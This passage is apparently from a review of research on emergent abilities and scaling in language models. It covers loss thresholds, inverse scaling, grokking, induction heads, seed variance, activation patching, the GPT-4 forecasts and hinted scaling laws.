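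Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, made the strongest case that some thresholds remain when the metric changes. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and compared them by training loss instead of size. On eight of 12 tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which were MMLU, a Chinese set of exam questions called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematical word problems, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores climbed gradually. Models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights followed the same curves, so a smaller model trained for longer could match a larger one.

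Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability that the models assigned to the correct option stayed flat until about the same loss at which accuracy began to rise. The Brier score improved earlier, but only towards the 0.75 that a model can get by rating all four options equally. The question format does not explain the delay, since a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format improved from the start. They suspect that the harder questions in MMLU and C-Eval cause the delay.

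These results contradict the claim that jumps always vanish under a continuous metric. However, the curve shows a flat stretch followed by a slope, not a leap from failure to mastery. The evidence is also narrower than the number of models suggests. The 28 smaller models, each trained on at most 500 billion tokens, all stayed close to chance on the four difficult tests, so the threshold comes from copies saved during just three long training runs. Du and colleagues also did not try continuous metrics on the word problems, where exact-match scoring might matter most.

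The threshold of 2.2 applies only to their experiment, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developers divide it into tokens. No one could have derived it from the scores of models with higher losses, because those scores were flat. Du and colleagues redefine an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. This definition does not depend on model size, but it does not make emergent abilities easier to predict.

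### Same data, same loss

The idea that loss matters more than size has since gained support. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, examined more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They found that one formula generally links a model's loss on ordinary text to its loss on a downstream task:

task loss = K × (text loss − E₁)^k + E₂

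E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses the model could reach on the text and on the task, and K and k are fitted constants. Changing the training data moved the whole curve. Changing the model's size, the length of text it could read at once or the training algorithm's settings made almost no difference, and neither did replacing a transformer with Mamba, a quite different kind of network.

Two models can predict general text equally well and still differ greatly on exam questions if they were trained on different text. A Llama transformer with 417 million weights and a Mamba model with 421 million, both trained on a web collection called C4, had similar average losses on ordinary text (3.58 and 3.61) and on five downstream tests (4.78 and 4.75). Another Llama model of the same size, trained on web pages selected for educational value, also had an average text loss of 3.58, but its average loss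 on the tests was 4.04. The difference was far larger on the exam questions in MMLU, where its loss was 2.24 and the first Llama model's was 5.33.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect models trained on the same data to the same loss to perform very similarly. But they measured the models' loss on correct answers, not how often the models chose those answers, so their results don't establish that such models have the same abilities. The formula fitted Mamba's loss on a set of difficult science questions even though its accuracy there never exceeded chance. Most of the models they trained themselves were also small. The result supports Du's practice of comparing models by loss when the training data are the same, but it doesn't show at what loss a given ability will appear.

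In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) take a position between the two original camps. They conclude from the literature that well-chosen metrics remove only some of the irregularity in downstream scores, and cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. They consider the link between loss and ability reliable enough to base experiments on, as long as the training data stay the same.

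### When larger models do worse

On some tasks, scores fall as models grow. This pattern, known as inverse scaling, conflicts with the expectation that a lower loss improves performance on every task. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find such tasks. Entrants submitted 99 tasks, which they could check on GPT-3 beforehand. The organisers then tested the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind to make sure that the pattern was not specific to one model family.

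Eleven tasks won prizes. Human workers agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time, so the fault did not lie in confusing questions. McKenzie and colleagues propose four causes:

- A model may follow text it has memorised instead of its instructions. Asked to repeat a sentence that contains the misspelling "prios", larger models more often corrected it to "priors".
- It may imitate bad reasoning in its training data. One task asks for a simple logical inference: if P implies Q, and Q is false, then P is false.
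- It may solve an easier problem than the one in the prompt, such as answering a question as if the word "not" were missing.
- It may draw the wrong lesson from correct examples.

The hindsight neglect task illustrates the last cause. As *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, the prompt describes several bets and labels each as worth taking or not. In every example, bets with good odds won and bets with bad odds lost. The final question breaks this pattern, perhaps with a bet that had good odds but lost. A model that has learned to judge bets by their results will say this one was a mistake.

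The contest rewarded people for finding tasks like these, so the winning tasks show that inverse scaling happens, but not that it is common. Some of the trends also reversed when a larger model was tested. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran all eleven tasks on PaLM, whose largest version took about five times as much computation to train as any model in the contest's original tests. As model size increased, performance fell and then rose on six tasks, kept falling on four, and improved throughout on one.

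Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest that each task contains a distractor task, such as correcting the spelling when the instruction is to copy. On this account, the smallest models can do neither task and score near chance. Medium-sized models learn to do the distractor task, which lowers their scores below chance, while the largest models can ignore it. This explanation is plausible, but Wei, Kim and colleagues did not test it and call it speculative. Even when scores rose again at the largest size, the largest PaLM model often did no better than the smallest.

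The shape of the curve also depended on the prompt. Adding one solved example to the prompt turned the four remaining downward trends into flat or U-shaped ones. On the logical inference task, an example with written-out reasoning brought PaLM models of every size close to 100% accuracy. Such a trend depends on the combination of model, task and prompt, so it should not be treated as a fixed property of the model family.

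More recent models show inverse scaling too. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports 115 benchmark problems on which larger models did worse, in families that include Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral. These made up between 3.9% and 11.3% of each benchmark's problems. On such problems, Llama models with 2 to 13 billion weights scored 48% to 68%, and those with 70 to 405 billion scored 41% to 54%. In any large set of questions, some will favour smaller models by chance, and the effect will look large if it is measured only on questions selected for showing it. Chance is less likely to explain all of the pattern, however, because it recurs within several families.

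Accuracy can also fall when a model stays the same size but uses more computation to work out its answer. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks on which this happens.

U-shaped curves are in some ways worse for forecasting than flat ones. A forecaster who sees a flat line at least knows that the models have not yet learned the task, whereas one who sees a steady decline may confidently predict further decline and get even the direction wrong. McKenzie and colleagues also found a task on which performance improved at first and then deteriorated, so a forecaster could just as easily make the opposite mistake and wrongly predict further improvement.

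### One run per size

Almost all of these comparisons use only one training run at each size, because large runs are expensive. Two runs that differ only in their random seed can produce models with different abilities, so a jump in performance between neighbouring sizes may partly reflect luck. Testing a model on more questions reduces the error in its score, but it can't show how another run at that size would have turned out.

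Models in the same family often differ in more than size. All the GPT-3 models that Wei and colleagues list were trained on 300 billion tokens, but the LaMDA model with 29 billion weights was trained on 132 billion, the next larger one on 292 billion and the largest on 674 billion. LaMDA's scores on the arithmetic test began to rise sharply at the first of those increases in data. Plotting the scores against the number of weights would make the whole improvement look like an effect of size. Plotting them against total computation includes the extra data, but still cannot separate its effect from that of size.

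Comparisons between model families are harder to interpret. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, PaLM with 62 billion weights beat chance while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not, even though PaLM was also trained with less computation. Wei and colleagues suggest that the reason may be better data, including more computer code and languages, or differences in design, such as PaLM's splitting of numbers into single digits. They could not tell which, because isolating each difference would have required repeatedly training large models, which they considered too expensive.

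## Training experiments that watch an ability appear

Small networks take so little compute to train that researchers can save copies throughout training and repeat the same run with hundreds of random seeds. This lets them see when an ability forms and whether another run would also produce it, which they can't learn by comparing finished models.

### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained transformers with about 400,000 weights on tables of arithmetic. One table held division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round after 96, as hours on a clock wrap round after 12. The network trained on half the entries and had to fill in the rest. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the symbols did not show that 5 comes after 4.

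The network answered nearly all its training examples correctly within 1,000 steps. It did little better than guessing on the entries left out of training until about 100,000 steps, and was nearly perfect on them only near a million. Power and colleagues used the term "grokking" for this jump in accuracy on new examples long after a network has fitted its training data.

The delay between learning the training examples and succeeding on new ones, known as grokking, depended heavily on the amount of data. One task was to fill in a table showing the result of combining any two reorderings of five objects. When the training set contained about 25% to 30% of the table's entries, removing one percentage point lengthened the typical delay by 40% to 50%. With larger training sets, accuracy on old and new examples rose more closely together. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) later produced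 grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. The delay therefore depends as much on the training set-up as on the task.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) worked out what one such network computes and showed that it learns gradually, although from the outside it seems to learn nothing useful for most of its training and then everything at once. The network had a single layer and learned addition modulo 113, where 100 + 20 gives 7, from 30% of the 12,769 possible sums.

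The network turns each number into an angle, like a position on a clock face with 113 hours. A frequency, k, sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind round the face. To add a and b, the network adds their angles, and it then scores each candidate answer c in proportion to

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. With a single frequency, some wrong answer always scores above 0.99. The network avoids near-ties by adding up the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5, while an answer that is too high or too low by one scores about −2.

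Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting parts of the network's output. The loss rose considerably when they deleted any one of the five frequencies, and fell by 70% when they deleted everything except those five, so the rest of the output had been increasing the loss.

They then measured how well the network did at each stage of training, both with only those five frequencies and without them. During the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training sums. Over the next 8,000 passes it relied increasingly on the circular method, although its loss on new sums stayed flat. That loss then fell suddenly between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as the network shed its memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute this last step to weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights and so favours solutions with smaller weights. Their networks did not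 grok without weight decay or some similar constraint.

The ability therefore formed gradually before it suddenly showed. But nobody could have used these measurements to forecast the jump, because choosing the five frequencies required the finished network. Nanda and colleagues add that they have no general way to predict when such a jump will come.

An explanation like this one does not automatically apply to other training settings or tasks. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), changing the training settings can lead networks to use a quite different mechanism for the same sums. Multiplication also looked much messier than addition until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that researchers had been analysing it with the wrong kind of wave. The network multiplies by replacing numbers with exponents and adding those.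 Modulo 7, for example, 2 equals 3² and 4 equals 3⁴, so 2 × 4 equals 3⁶, which is 1. Power and colleagues had pointed out this equivalence between the two tasks in 2022, but they had not found the method in a network's weights.

### Induction heads

In grokking, accuracy on held-out data jumps after the network has already fitted its training data. In language models, the training loss itself can also drop suddenly. The best-studied example involves attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier tokens it draws information from.

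An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it there. If "The cat" appears again after "The cat sat on the mat", the head makes "sat" more likely to come next. It normally depends on a head in an earlier layer that adds information about the previous token to each token's representation, so ordinary transformers need at least two layers to form an induction head.

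Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, a narrow window in which the models also became much better at using context. Before the window, their loss on the 500th token of a passage was less than 0.15 below their loss on the 50th. Afterwards the gap was about 0.4, which corresponds to giving the later token about one and a half times the probability of the earlier one. The gap was similar across model sizes and stayed about the same for the rest of training. The change left a visible bump in the average loss curve.

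Two changes that happen together may share a cause, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened. They changed the model design so that a single attention head could use the previous token without help from another layer. One-layer models, which had never made much use of context, then learned to do so, and deeper models learned to do so earlier. When the researchers removed the induction heads from small trained models that had only attention layers, almost all the benefit of context disappeared. They did not run this test on their largest models, and for some of those they had only 15 saved copies from training, so the evidence for the largest models is mostly correlational.

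This sudden change is also fairly predictable. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the number of training tokens at which induction heads form is roughly

e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

where B is the number of text sequences the model processes before each change to its weights and C is the length of each sequence in tokens. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 46 million tokens. With 512 sequences, it gives about 407 million. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion weights, and three seeds gave similar results in each of the six set-ups that Aoyama and colleagues repeated. The correlation between formula and observation was 0.986. Much of that is a fit to finished runs, so forecasting new ones would be a harder test, but a developer knows both B and C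 before training starts.

The formula may not carry over to other data. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a simplified task, the training time needed for induction heads to form grows with the square of the context length. Aoyama's models, trained on natural text, needed fewer updates when sequences were longer, although they processed more tokens in total.

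### Hundreds of runs of the same network

Other abilities depend much more on the seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on two tasks, using 250 seeds at each model size for counting and 200 for addition. The counting networks received two numbers and had to list every number from the first to the second. They trained on lists of up to 30 numbers and were tested on lists of 60. The addition networks trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers.

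At many network sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. When Zhao and colleagues plotted accuracy against size separately for each seed, accuracy rose smoothly for some seeds and jumped suddenly for others. The same seed produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes, so each plot was in effect a series of independent draws.

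A worked example shows how this can make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose that a successful run scores 90% and a failed one 5%, and that a larger model raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.6. The average score rises from 39% to 56%. The typical run, however, goes from 5% to 90%, because failure was the more common outcome before and success is now. A researcher who trains one model at each size will see one of four results:

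| Smaller model | Larger model | Chance | Appearance on a plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | A sudden leap |
| Fails | Fails | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | No ability at either size |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | Ability at both sizes |
| Succeeds | Fails | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | A sudden collapse |

The addition results followed this pattern. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average rose more gradually. The share of runs that scored above 20% and the average score of those runs also rose gradually, except at three layers, where a cluster of successful runs suddenly appeared. Networks with one or two layers did not succeed, and Zhao and colleagues take three layers to be the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs did not succeed until the networks were larger still.

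In the counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose again as the networks became wider. This happened because the chance of a run succeeding fell and then rose, while the runs that did succeed kept improving. Some of the U-shaped curves found in large language models might have the same cause, but checking would require many runs at each size.

A model that fails to learn the correct rule may still have learned another one. In a third experiment, small language models were trained to turn statements into questions. Their training examples fitted two rules, one that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and one that moves the main clause's auxiliary. Only the second is correct English. The rules disagree on a sentence such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the first moves "doesn't" and the second moves "does". Most six-layer models learned to apply the correct rule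 to nearly every test sentence, while some consistently applied the wrong one. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70%, which suggests they had learned neither rule properly.

Repeating the full training of a large language model 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took finished Qwen2.5 models, randomized the weights in the final attention layer and the output layer, and trained the models further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture (an appendix gives 20 for the larger model). When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies of the model with half a billion weights scored close to zero. At 10%, the copies split into two groups, one still near zero and the other at 25% or above. Once the share exceeded 20%, every copy scored around 25% or better. Every copy of the model with 1.5 billion weights already reached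 that level at 10%.

Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so a model that scores zero is not answering in the required form. The two clusters differ mainly in whether the models learned the multiple-choice format. The copies also started with nearly all the same weights, so the experiment shows how chance can affect results late in training, but not its effect over a whole run.

The clusters also appear in measures that change continuously, so scoring without partial credit, which can turn a smooth improvement into a jump, does not explain them. For addition, Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with the loss on the worst token of each answer, and the runs still formed two groups. On MMLU, the loss on the correct answers was also clustered, and a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution. But the distribution of the loss on the training text had one smooth peak across 80 seeds,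 so a developer who watched only that loss would have seen little sign that the runs had split.

These results count against both sides of the dispute over emergent abilities. Schaeffer and colleagues had argued that most jumps come from the choice of metric, but successful and failed runs here differ under a continuous metric too. The results also complicate Wei and colleagues' description of abilities as absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, because two models of the same size can differ, and a model can learn an ability at a size well below that at which most runs learn it. Forecasters would need to estimate both the chance that a run succeeds and how well a successful run performs. Even with perfect estimates, a developer could not predict the outcome of a single expensive run. It is unknown whether the jumps in GPT-3 or PaLM arose this way, since the published plots show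 one run per size.

### Moving an ability to an earlier checkpoint

While Zhao and colleagues compared networks at the end of training, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for when an ability appears during training and what change inside the network produces it. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten runs from different seeds at each size. Most of these runs came from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which added nine runs with new seeds to the original run at each size and released about 7,000 checkpoints.

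Baherwani and colleagues tested four simple abilities: repeating a string, completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people received something. Each test consisted of one example, and a model passed if it gave the correct next token the highest probability. On the string task, all ten runs passed at 160 million and at 410 million weights, while some of the smaller models never did. The ability appeared at very different times in different runs, but earlier on average in larger models.

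The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. Probability is a continuous measure, so the scoring rule did not create this jump. But for most of training the checkpoints are 1,000 steps (about 2 billion tokens) apart, and the change could have been gradual within that gap. Different examples of the same task became solvable at different times, so an average over many examples would look smoother than any one of them. The quantization model offers a similar explanation for the smoothness of the overall loss.

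At the jump, some attention heads stopped spreading their attention widely and focused on particular tokens. To test whether this change caused the new ability, Baherwani and colleagues used activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method with two prompts. A researcher runs a model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal values, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites some of the internal values with the saved ones, and checks whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. If it does, the overwritten part carries information about the landmark.

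Baherwani and colleagues kept the prompt the same and swapped values between two checkpoints of one training run:

1. They found the first checkpoint that passed the test and the checkpoint just before it.
2. They ran the later one on the prompt and saved each head's attention pattern, a table of how strongly each token draws on each earlier token.
3. They ran the earlier one on the same prompt, replacing one head's pattern with the saved one. The information that the head carried from those tokens still came from the earlier checkpoint.
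4. They recorded how much the probability of the correct token rose, and repeated this for every head.
5. They set aside heads that had merely shifted attention towards the first token of the prompt, a common habit with no clear connection to the task, and ranked the others.
6. They replaced the patterns of several top-ranked heads at once, up to 16.

Replacing more heads raised the probability further, and replacing the full set recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. The earlier checkpoint could then give an answer that it would otherwise have needed more training to produce.

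This is good evidence of cause, because only the attention patterns changed. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish between showing that a part of the network is sufficient for a behaviour and showing that it is necessary. Restoring the behaviour by patching a part shows that the part is sufficient, given the rest of the network. To show that it is necessary, the researcher has to put the old values into the working model and see whether the behaviour fails. The two tests can give different results. If either of two heads can do a job, restoring one is enough, but disabling one changes little because the other takes over. Restoring one alone does nothing if the job needs both, although disabling either one breaks it.

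Copying the 16 heads' attention patterns into an earlier checkpoint tests whether those patterns are enough for it to do the task. The result shows that the earlier checkpoint could already do the rest of the task and mainly failed to attend to the right tokens. It doesn't show that the 16 heads were necessary, or why their patterns formed when they did during training. The saved patterns are also specific to one prompt, and when the task is to repeat a string, a pattern that points to the right token provides much of the solution. The patched model solved that prompt with help, but it did not gain the ability to find the right token in a new one.

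Baherwani and colleagues chose the heads by their effect on the same example they used to demonstrate the result, which makes the recovery look somewhat better than it would on a fresh example. They did check whether using different examples led them to select the same heads in the 410-million-weight models. On average, the heads in common made up 23% of all the heads selected, compared with about 5% expected by chance, though in one run the figure was only 7%.

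Ranking heads one at a time can also miss those that matter only in combination. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, compared patching two parts separately with patching them together in 185 runs of three language models. In 171 runs, the mean square of a predicted interaction between the parts was more than ten times as large when they patched both at once. The error from patching separately isn't always large. In one well-studied pair of heads in GPT-2, changing the first altered the second's effect by only 2.6% of its typical size. Patching 16 heads together, as Baherwani and colleagues did, catches interactions among those 16 but not their interactions with heads that the ranking left out.

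Baherwani and colleagues' artificial tasks provide more direct evidence about training. In one, a transformer reads 16 random bits and must produce 16 new ones, each of which depends on whether three particular input bits contain an odd or even number of ones. The loss stayed flat and then fell in a series of sudden drops. They examined one drop closely and found that two attention heads had just learned which three bits determine one of the outputs. When they nudged the heads towards the correct bits during training, the network learned smoothly and almost immediately. In a harder version, with eight relevant bits for each output, the network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without the nudge and learned the task in under 1,000 with it.

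Longer inputs made the delay before improvement longer, even when the rule was simple. In another task, each cell in a row depended on three neighbouring cells in the row before. With 512 cells per row, the network made no progress in 10,000 steps, but when nudged towards the correct pattern it began to improve after about 100. So in these tasks the delay came from finding which parts of the input mattered. Baherwani and colleagues could supply the correct pattern because they had designed the tasks, but natural language has no single correct pattern. They leave open whether the result holds for more sophisticated abilities or for models with more than a billion weights.

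### Chance in larger models

Ordinary benchmark scores vary much less between seeds than one might expect from these experiments. Van der Wal and colleagues found that, among the 50 Pythia runs, those of the same size had similar average accuracy, except for two runs at 410 million weights whose training loss had spiked. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds of the same set-up.

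Models with similar average scores can still behave differently. When van der Wal and colleagues compared individual multiple-choice answers, runs of the same size agreed only moderately, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They could identify the two bad runs from statistics of the weights, even with a method fitted to smaller models, but only after about 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, when most of the cost of the run had already been incurred.

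Random seeds may matter less as models grow. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that when larger models are trained from different seeds, their predictions become more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models do not. Zhao's and Baherwani's larger models also succeeded more reliably, but on tasks that smaller models could sometimes do. On harder tasks, at the limit of a larger model's ability, the outcome may again depend on chance.

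Testing that would take many runs. If the chance of success rises from 0.4 at one size to 0.6 at a larger one, and researchers train ten models at each size, the smaller models will succeed at least as often as the larger ones about one time in four. With a hundred models at each size, this would happen less than one time in a hundred. Van der Wal and colleagues list several sets of repeated runs, but the set with the largest models contains only ten, each with 7 billion weights, and its intermediate checkpoints are not public. A hundred runs the size of Chinchilla's would take about 6 × 10^25 FLOPs. Nobody has published a study of this kind at the scale of today's leading models, so it isn't known which of their abilities would reappear if developers retrained them with a different seed.

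## Predicting a larger model from smaller ones

A developer that can afford only one full-size training run trains small models first and extrapolates from their results. Most published tests of this practice are retrospective. Researchers set aside the scores of the largest existing model, fit a curve to the smaller models' scores and check how well it predicts the ones they set aside. Such tests are useful, but researchers who already know the answer may unintentionally adjust their method until it works. Forecasts recorded before the large model has finished training are better evidence, but few have been published.

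### The GPT-4 forecasts

The best-known examples come from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI forecast GPT-4's success at writing short programs and its loss on internal company code that was kept out of the training data.

For the loss, OpenAI fitted the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

to smaller models built in the same way, none of which used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. C is the training computation, and c corresponds to E in the Chinchilla formula. The exponent b is negative, so the other term shrinks as C grows. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training started and used no partial results from the run. The final loss landed very close to the curve.

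The programming forecast used HumanEval, a set of problems that ask for short Python functions. A model can try each problem many times, and its pass rate is the share of attempts that succeed. For a group of problems, OpenAI found that roughly

−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

where α and k are positive constants. Suppose the left-hand side is 4 for a model with a ten-thousandth of the target's computation and 3 for one with a thousandth. Each tenfold increase in computation then multiplies it by 0.75, which gives 1.27 for the target. Converted back into a typical pass rate, the two small models solve problems 1.8% and 5% of the time, and the forecast for the large one is 28%.

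OpenAI recorded its HumanEval forecasts for GPT-4 before training finished, using only information available before training began. It left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecasts were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

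These forecasts are impressive because they relied on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation, although OpenAI published them together with the results, so outsiders have only its word that it made them beforehand. They were also narrow, because the formula can only be fitted to problems that every model solves at least once, given enough attempts. That largely excludes emergent abilities, and the 15 omitted problems were probably where a surprise was most likely. The report also gives no advance forecast for the professional exams. GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, up from around the bottom 10% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

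OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. Its example was hindsight neglect, a betting task on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones. GPT-4 reversed this trend, so extrapolating from earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

OpenAI hoped that registering forecasts before large training runs would become a common goal. According to the website Backlist, the Marin team registered a forecast of the loss for a 10^23 FLOP run, and the model's final loss was lower than forecast. Such a public record lets outsiders check when the forecast was made as well as how the run turned out.

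### How often a simple law fits

Loss is the easy part. For downstream tasks, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, asked how often the scores follow a simple curve such as

y = a × e^(cx) + b

where y is the task score, x measures how badly the model predicts a held-out text, and a, b and c are fitted constants. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found a close fit on 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped, showed no trend or were too noisy to extrapolate.

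Seemingly harmless choices, such as which text is used to measure loss, could change the result. One study compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. On CoQA, a question-answering test, RedPajama looked better when the researchers measured loss on C4 text, and C4 looked better when they measured it on computer code, even though the models and their test scores were the same.

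Lourie and his co-authors also compared ten tasks that appeared in two separate studies, and gave three examples where the trends differed. Scores on a test of common-sense questions rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, perhaps because the studies differed in details such as the number of answer options. Scores on a reading test called BoolQ showed no trend in one study because the models in that study were too similar in loss, but a trend appeared across a wider range of models.

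The 39% figure is approximate. *Can Humans Reliably Detect Scaling Laws* looked at how consistently people and models can sort such plots, and reports a reliability of only 0.09 against a strict formal version of the criterion. It suggests that the original sorting by eye may have reflected more than the stated rule. Lourie and his co-authors also limit their conclusion to current practice, since better ways of measuring and fitting might make more tasks predictable. Still, a forecaster has to check whether a new task follows a simple curve rather than assume that it will.

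*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the unpredictability of multiple-choice scores to the probability that models put on the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 30%. If the three wrong answers get 25%, 25% and 20%, it answers correctly, but if they get 40%, 20% and 10%, it fails. Even a perfect forecast of the 30% would therefore not be enough to predict whether the model answers correctly.

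### Small models and long extrapolations

Even the loss laws depend on how carefully the small models are set up. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues fitted them to models with 4 to 34 million weights and tested them on a model with 268 million. Earlier work had found that laws fitted to models this small were unreliable, which Lourie and colleagues attribute to poorly chosen hyperparameters, the settings developers fix before training, such as how far each update moves the weights.

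Researchers tried random combinations of settings at each model size and kept the best. With 4 combinations per size, no scaling law was visible, and 16 were too few to estimate one. With 64, the law was clear but extrapolated badly. They needed 256 to get an accurate law. Small models are more sensitive to their settings, which explains why a short search hides the pattern. At 4 million weights, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A long search is practical at this scale because a single run with a billion weights takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

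The accurate law still can't be extrapolated indefinitely. Lourie and colleagues fitted it several times to independent samples, each with 128 runs at four sizes. The curves agreed near the data but diverged further from it, because the fits gave very different estimates of the loss that remains at any scale.

Under the Chinchilla formula with its original constants, the irreducible part of the loss would be only about a quarter of the total for a model with 4 million weights trained on 20 tokens per weight, compared with 87% for Chinchilla itself. Small models therefore provide little information about the part that makes up most of the large model's loss.

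Assumptions about irreducible loss can affect which design a developer chooses. Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put a transformer's normalization layers, which keep its internal values in a manageable range. Their extrapolations showed the design that did worse in their experiments overtaking the other at sizes beyond any they had tested, but only when they let each design have its own irreducible loss instead of assuming the same one for both. They trusted the results near the data and preferred the design that did better there, which was also easier to tune.

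Reported margins of error may not capture this uncertainty. In a simulation based on Pythia-like models, *Conformalized Scaling Laws* found that standard 95% intervals had joint coverage of only 61% at larger, held-out scales. Joint coverage is a demanding measure if it requires several intervals to be right at once, but the paper also notes that standard intervals rely on assumptions that extrapolation tends to violate.

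### Partial solutions as a source of trends

Many of the tests developers care about are too hard for small models to pass. Suppose one model can solve 0.03% of a kind of problem and a larger one 0.25%. The larger model solves about eight times as many, but on a test of 256 problems each is more likely than not to score zero. A curve fitted to zeros could start rising at almost any point. In the Qwen2.5 family, a standard S-shaped curve fitted to the two smallest models predicted that the model with 32 billion weights would score nearly 100% on competition mathematics, but it scored 12%.

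van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get round this by making the test easier in small steps. They write the hint level as H. In one version, called truncation, the model sees the beginning of a worked solution and has to continue. In another, called masking, it sees the solution with parts blanked out. At H = 0 the model takes the original test, and at H = 1 it sees the whole solution except the final answer.

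A hint adds information only if it helps stronger models more than weaker ones. As a control, van Adrichem and colleagues considered giving each model credit for the right answer with probability H. At H = 0.3, two models that would otherwise score zero both score 30%, even if their underlying abilities differ. The researchers prove that hints of this kind cannot improve a forecast. A partial solution can add information because the model still has to use it correctly to finish the work.

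Their joint formula treats computation and hints as two ways of moving along the same S-shaped curve. In a simplified form,

s = β₀ + β₁C + β₂H

accuracy = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

where C is now the base-10 logarithm of the training FLOPs, so that C = 20 means 10^20. β₁ is the benefit of ten times more computation, and β₂ is the benefit of a whole solution. The full version has six fitted constants, including a floor and a ceiling for the accuracy.

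Suppose β₀ = −46, β₁ = 2 and β₂ = 6. Two small models would then have these accuracies:

| Training computation | No hint | Half the solution | Whole solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 FLOPs | 0.03% | 0.7% | 12% |
| 10^20 FLOPs | 0.25% | 4.7% | 50% |

The scores without hints are too low to measure on a short test. But a forecaster can estimate the effect of ten times more computation from the scores with the whole solution, and the effect of the hint from the scores along each row. The forecaster can then subtract the hint's effect and add that of the extra computation. For a model with 10^23 FLOPs and no hint, s is −46 + 2 × 23 = 0, and the predicted accuracy is 50%.

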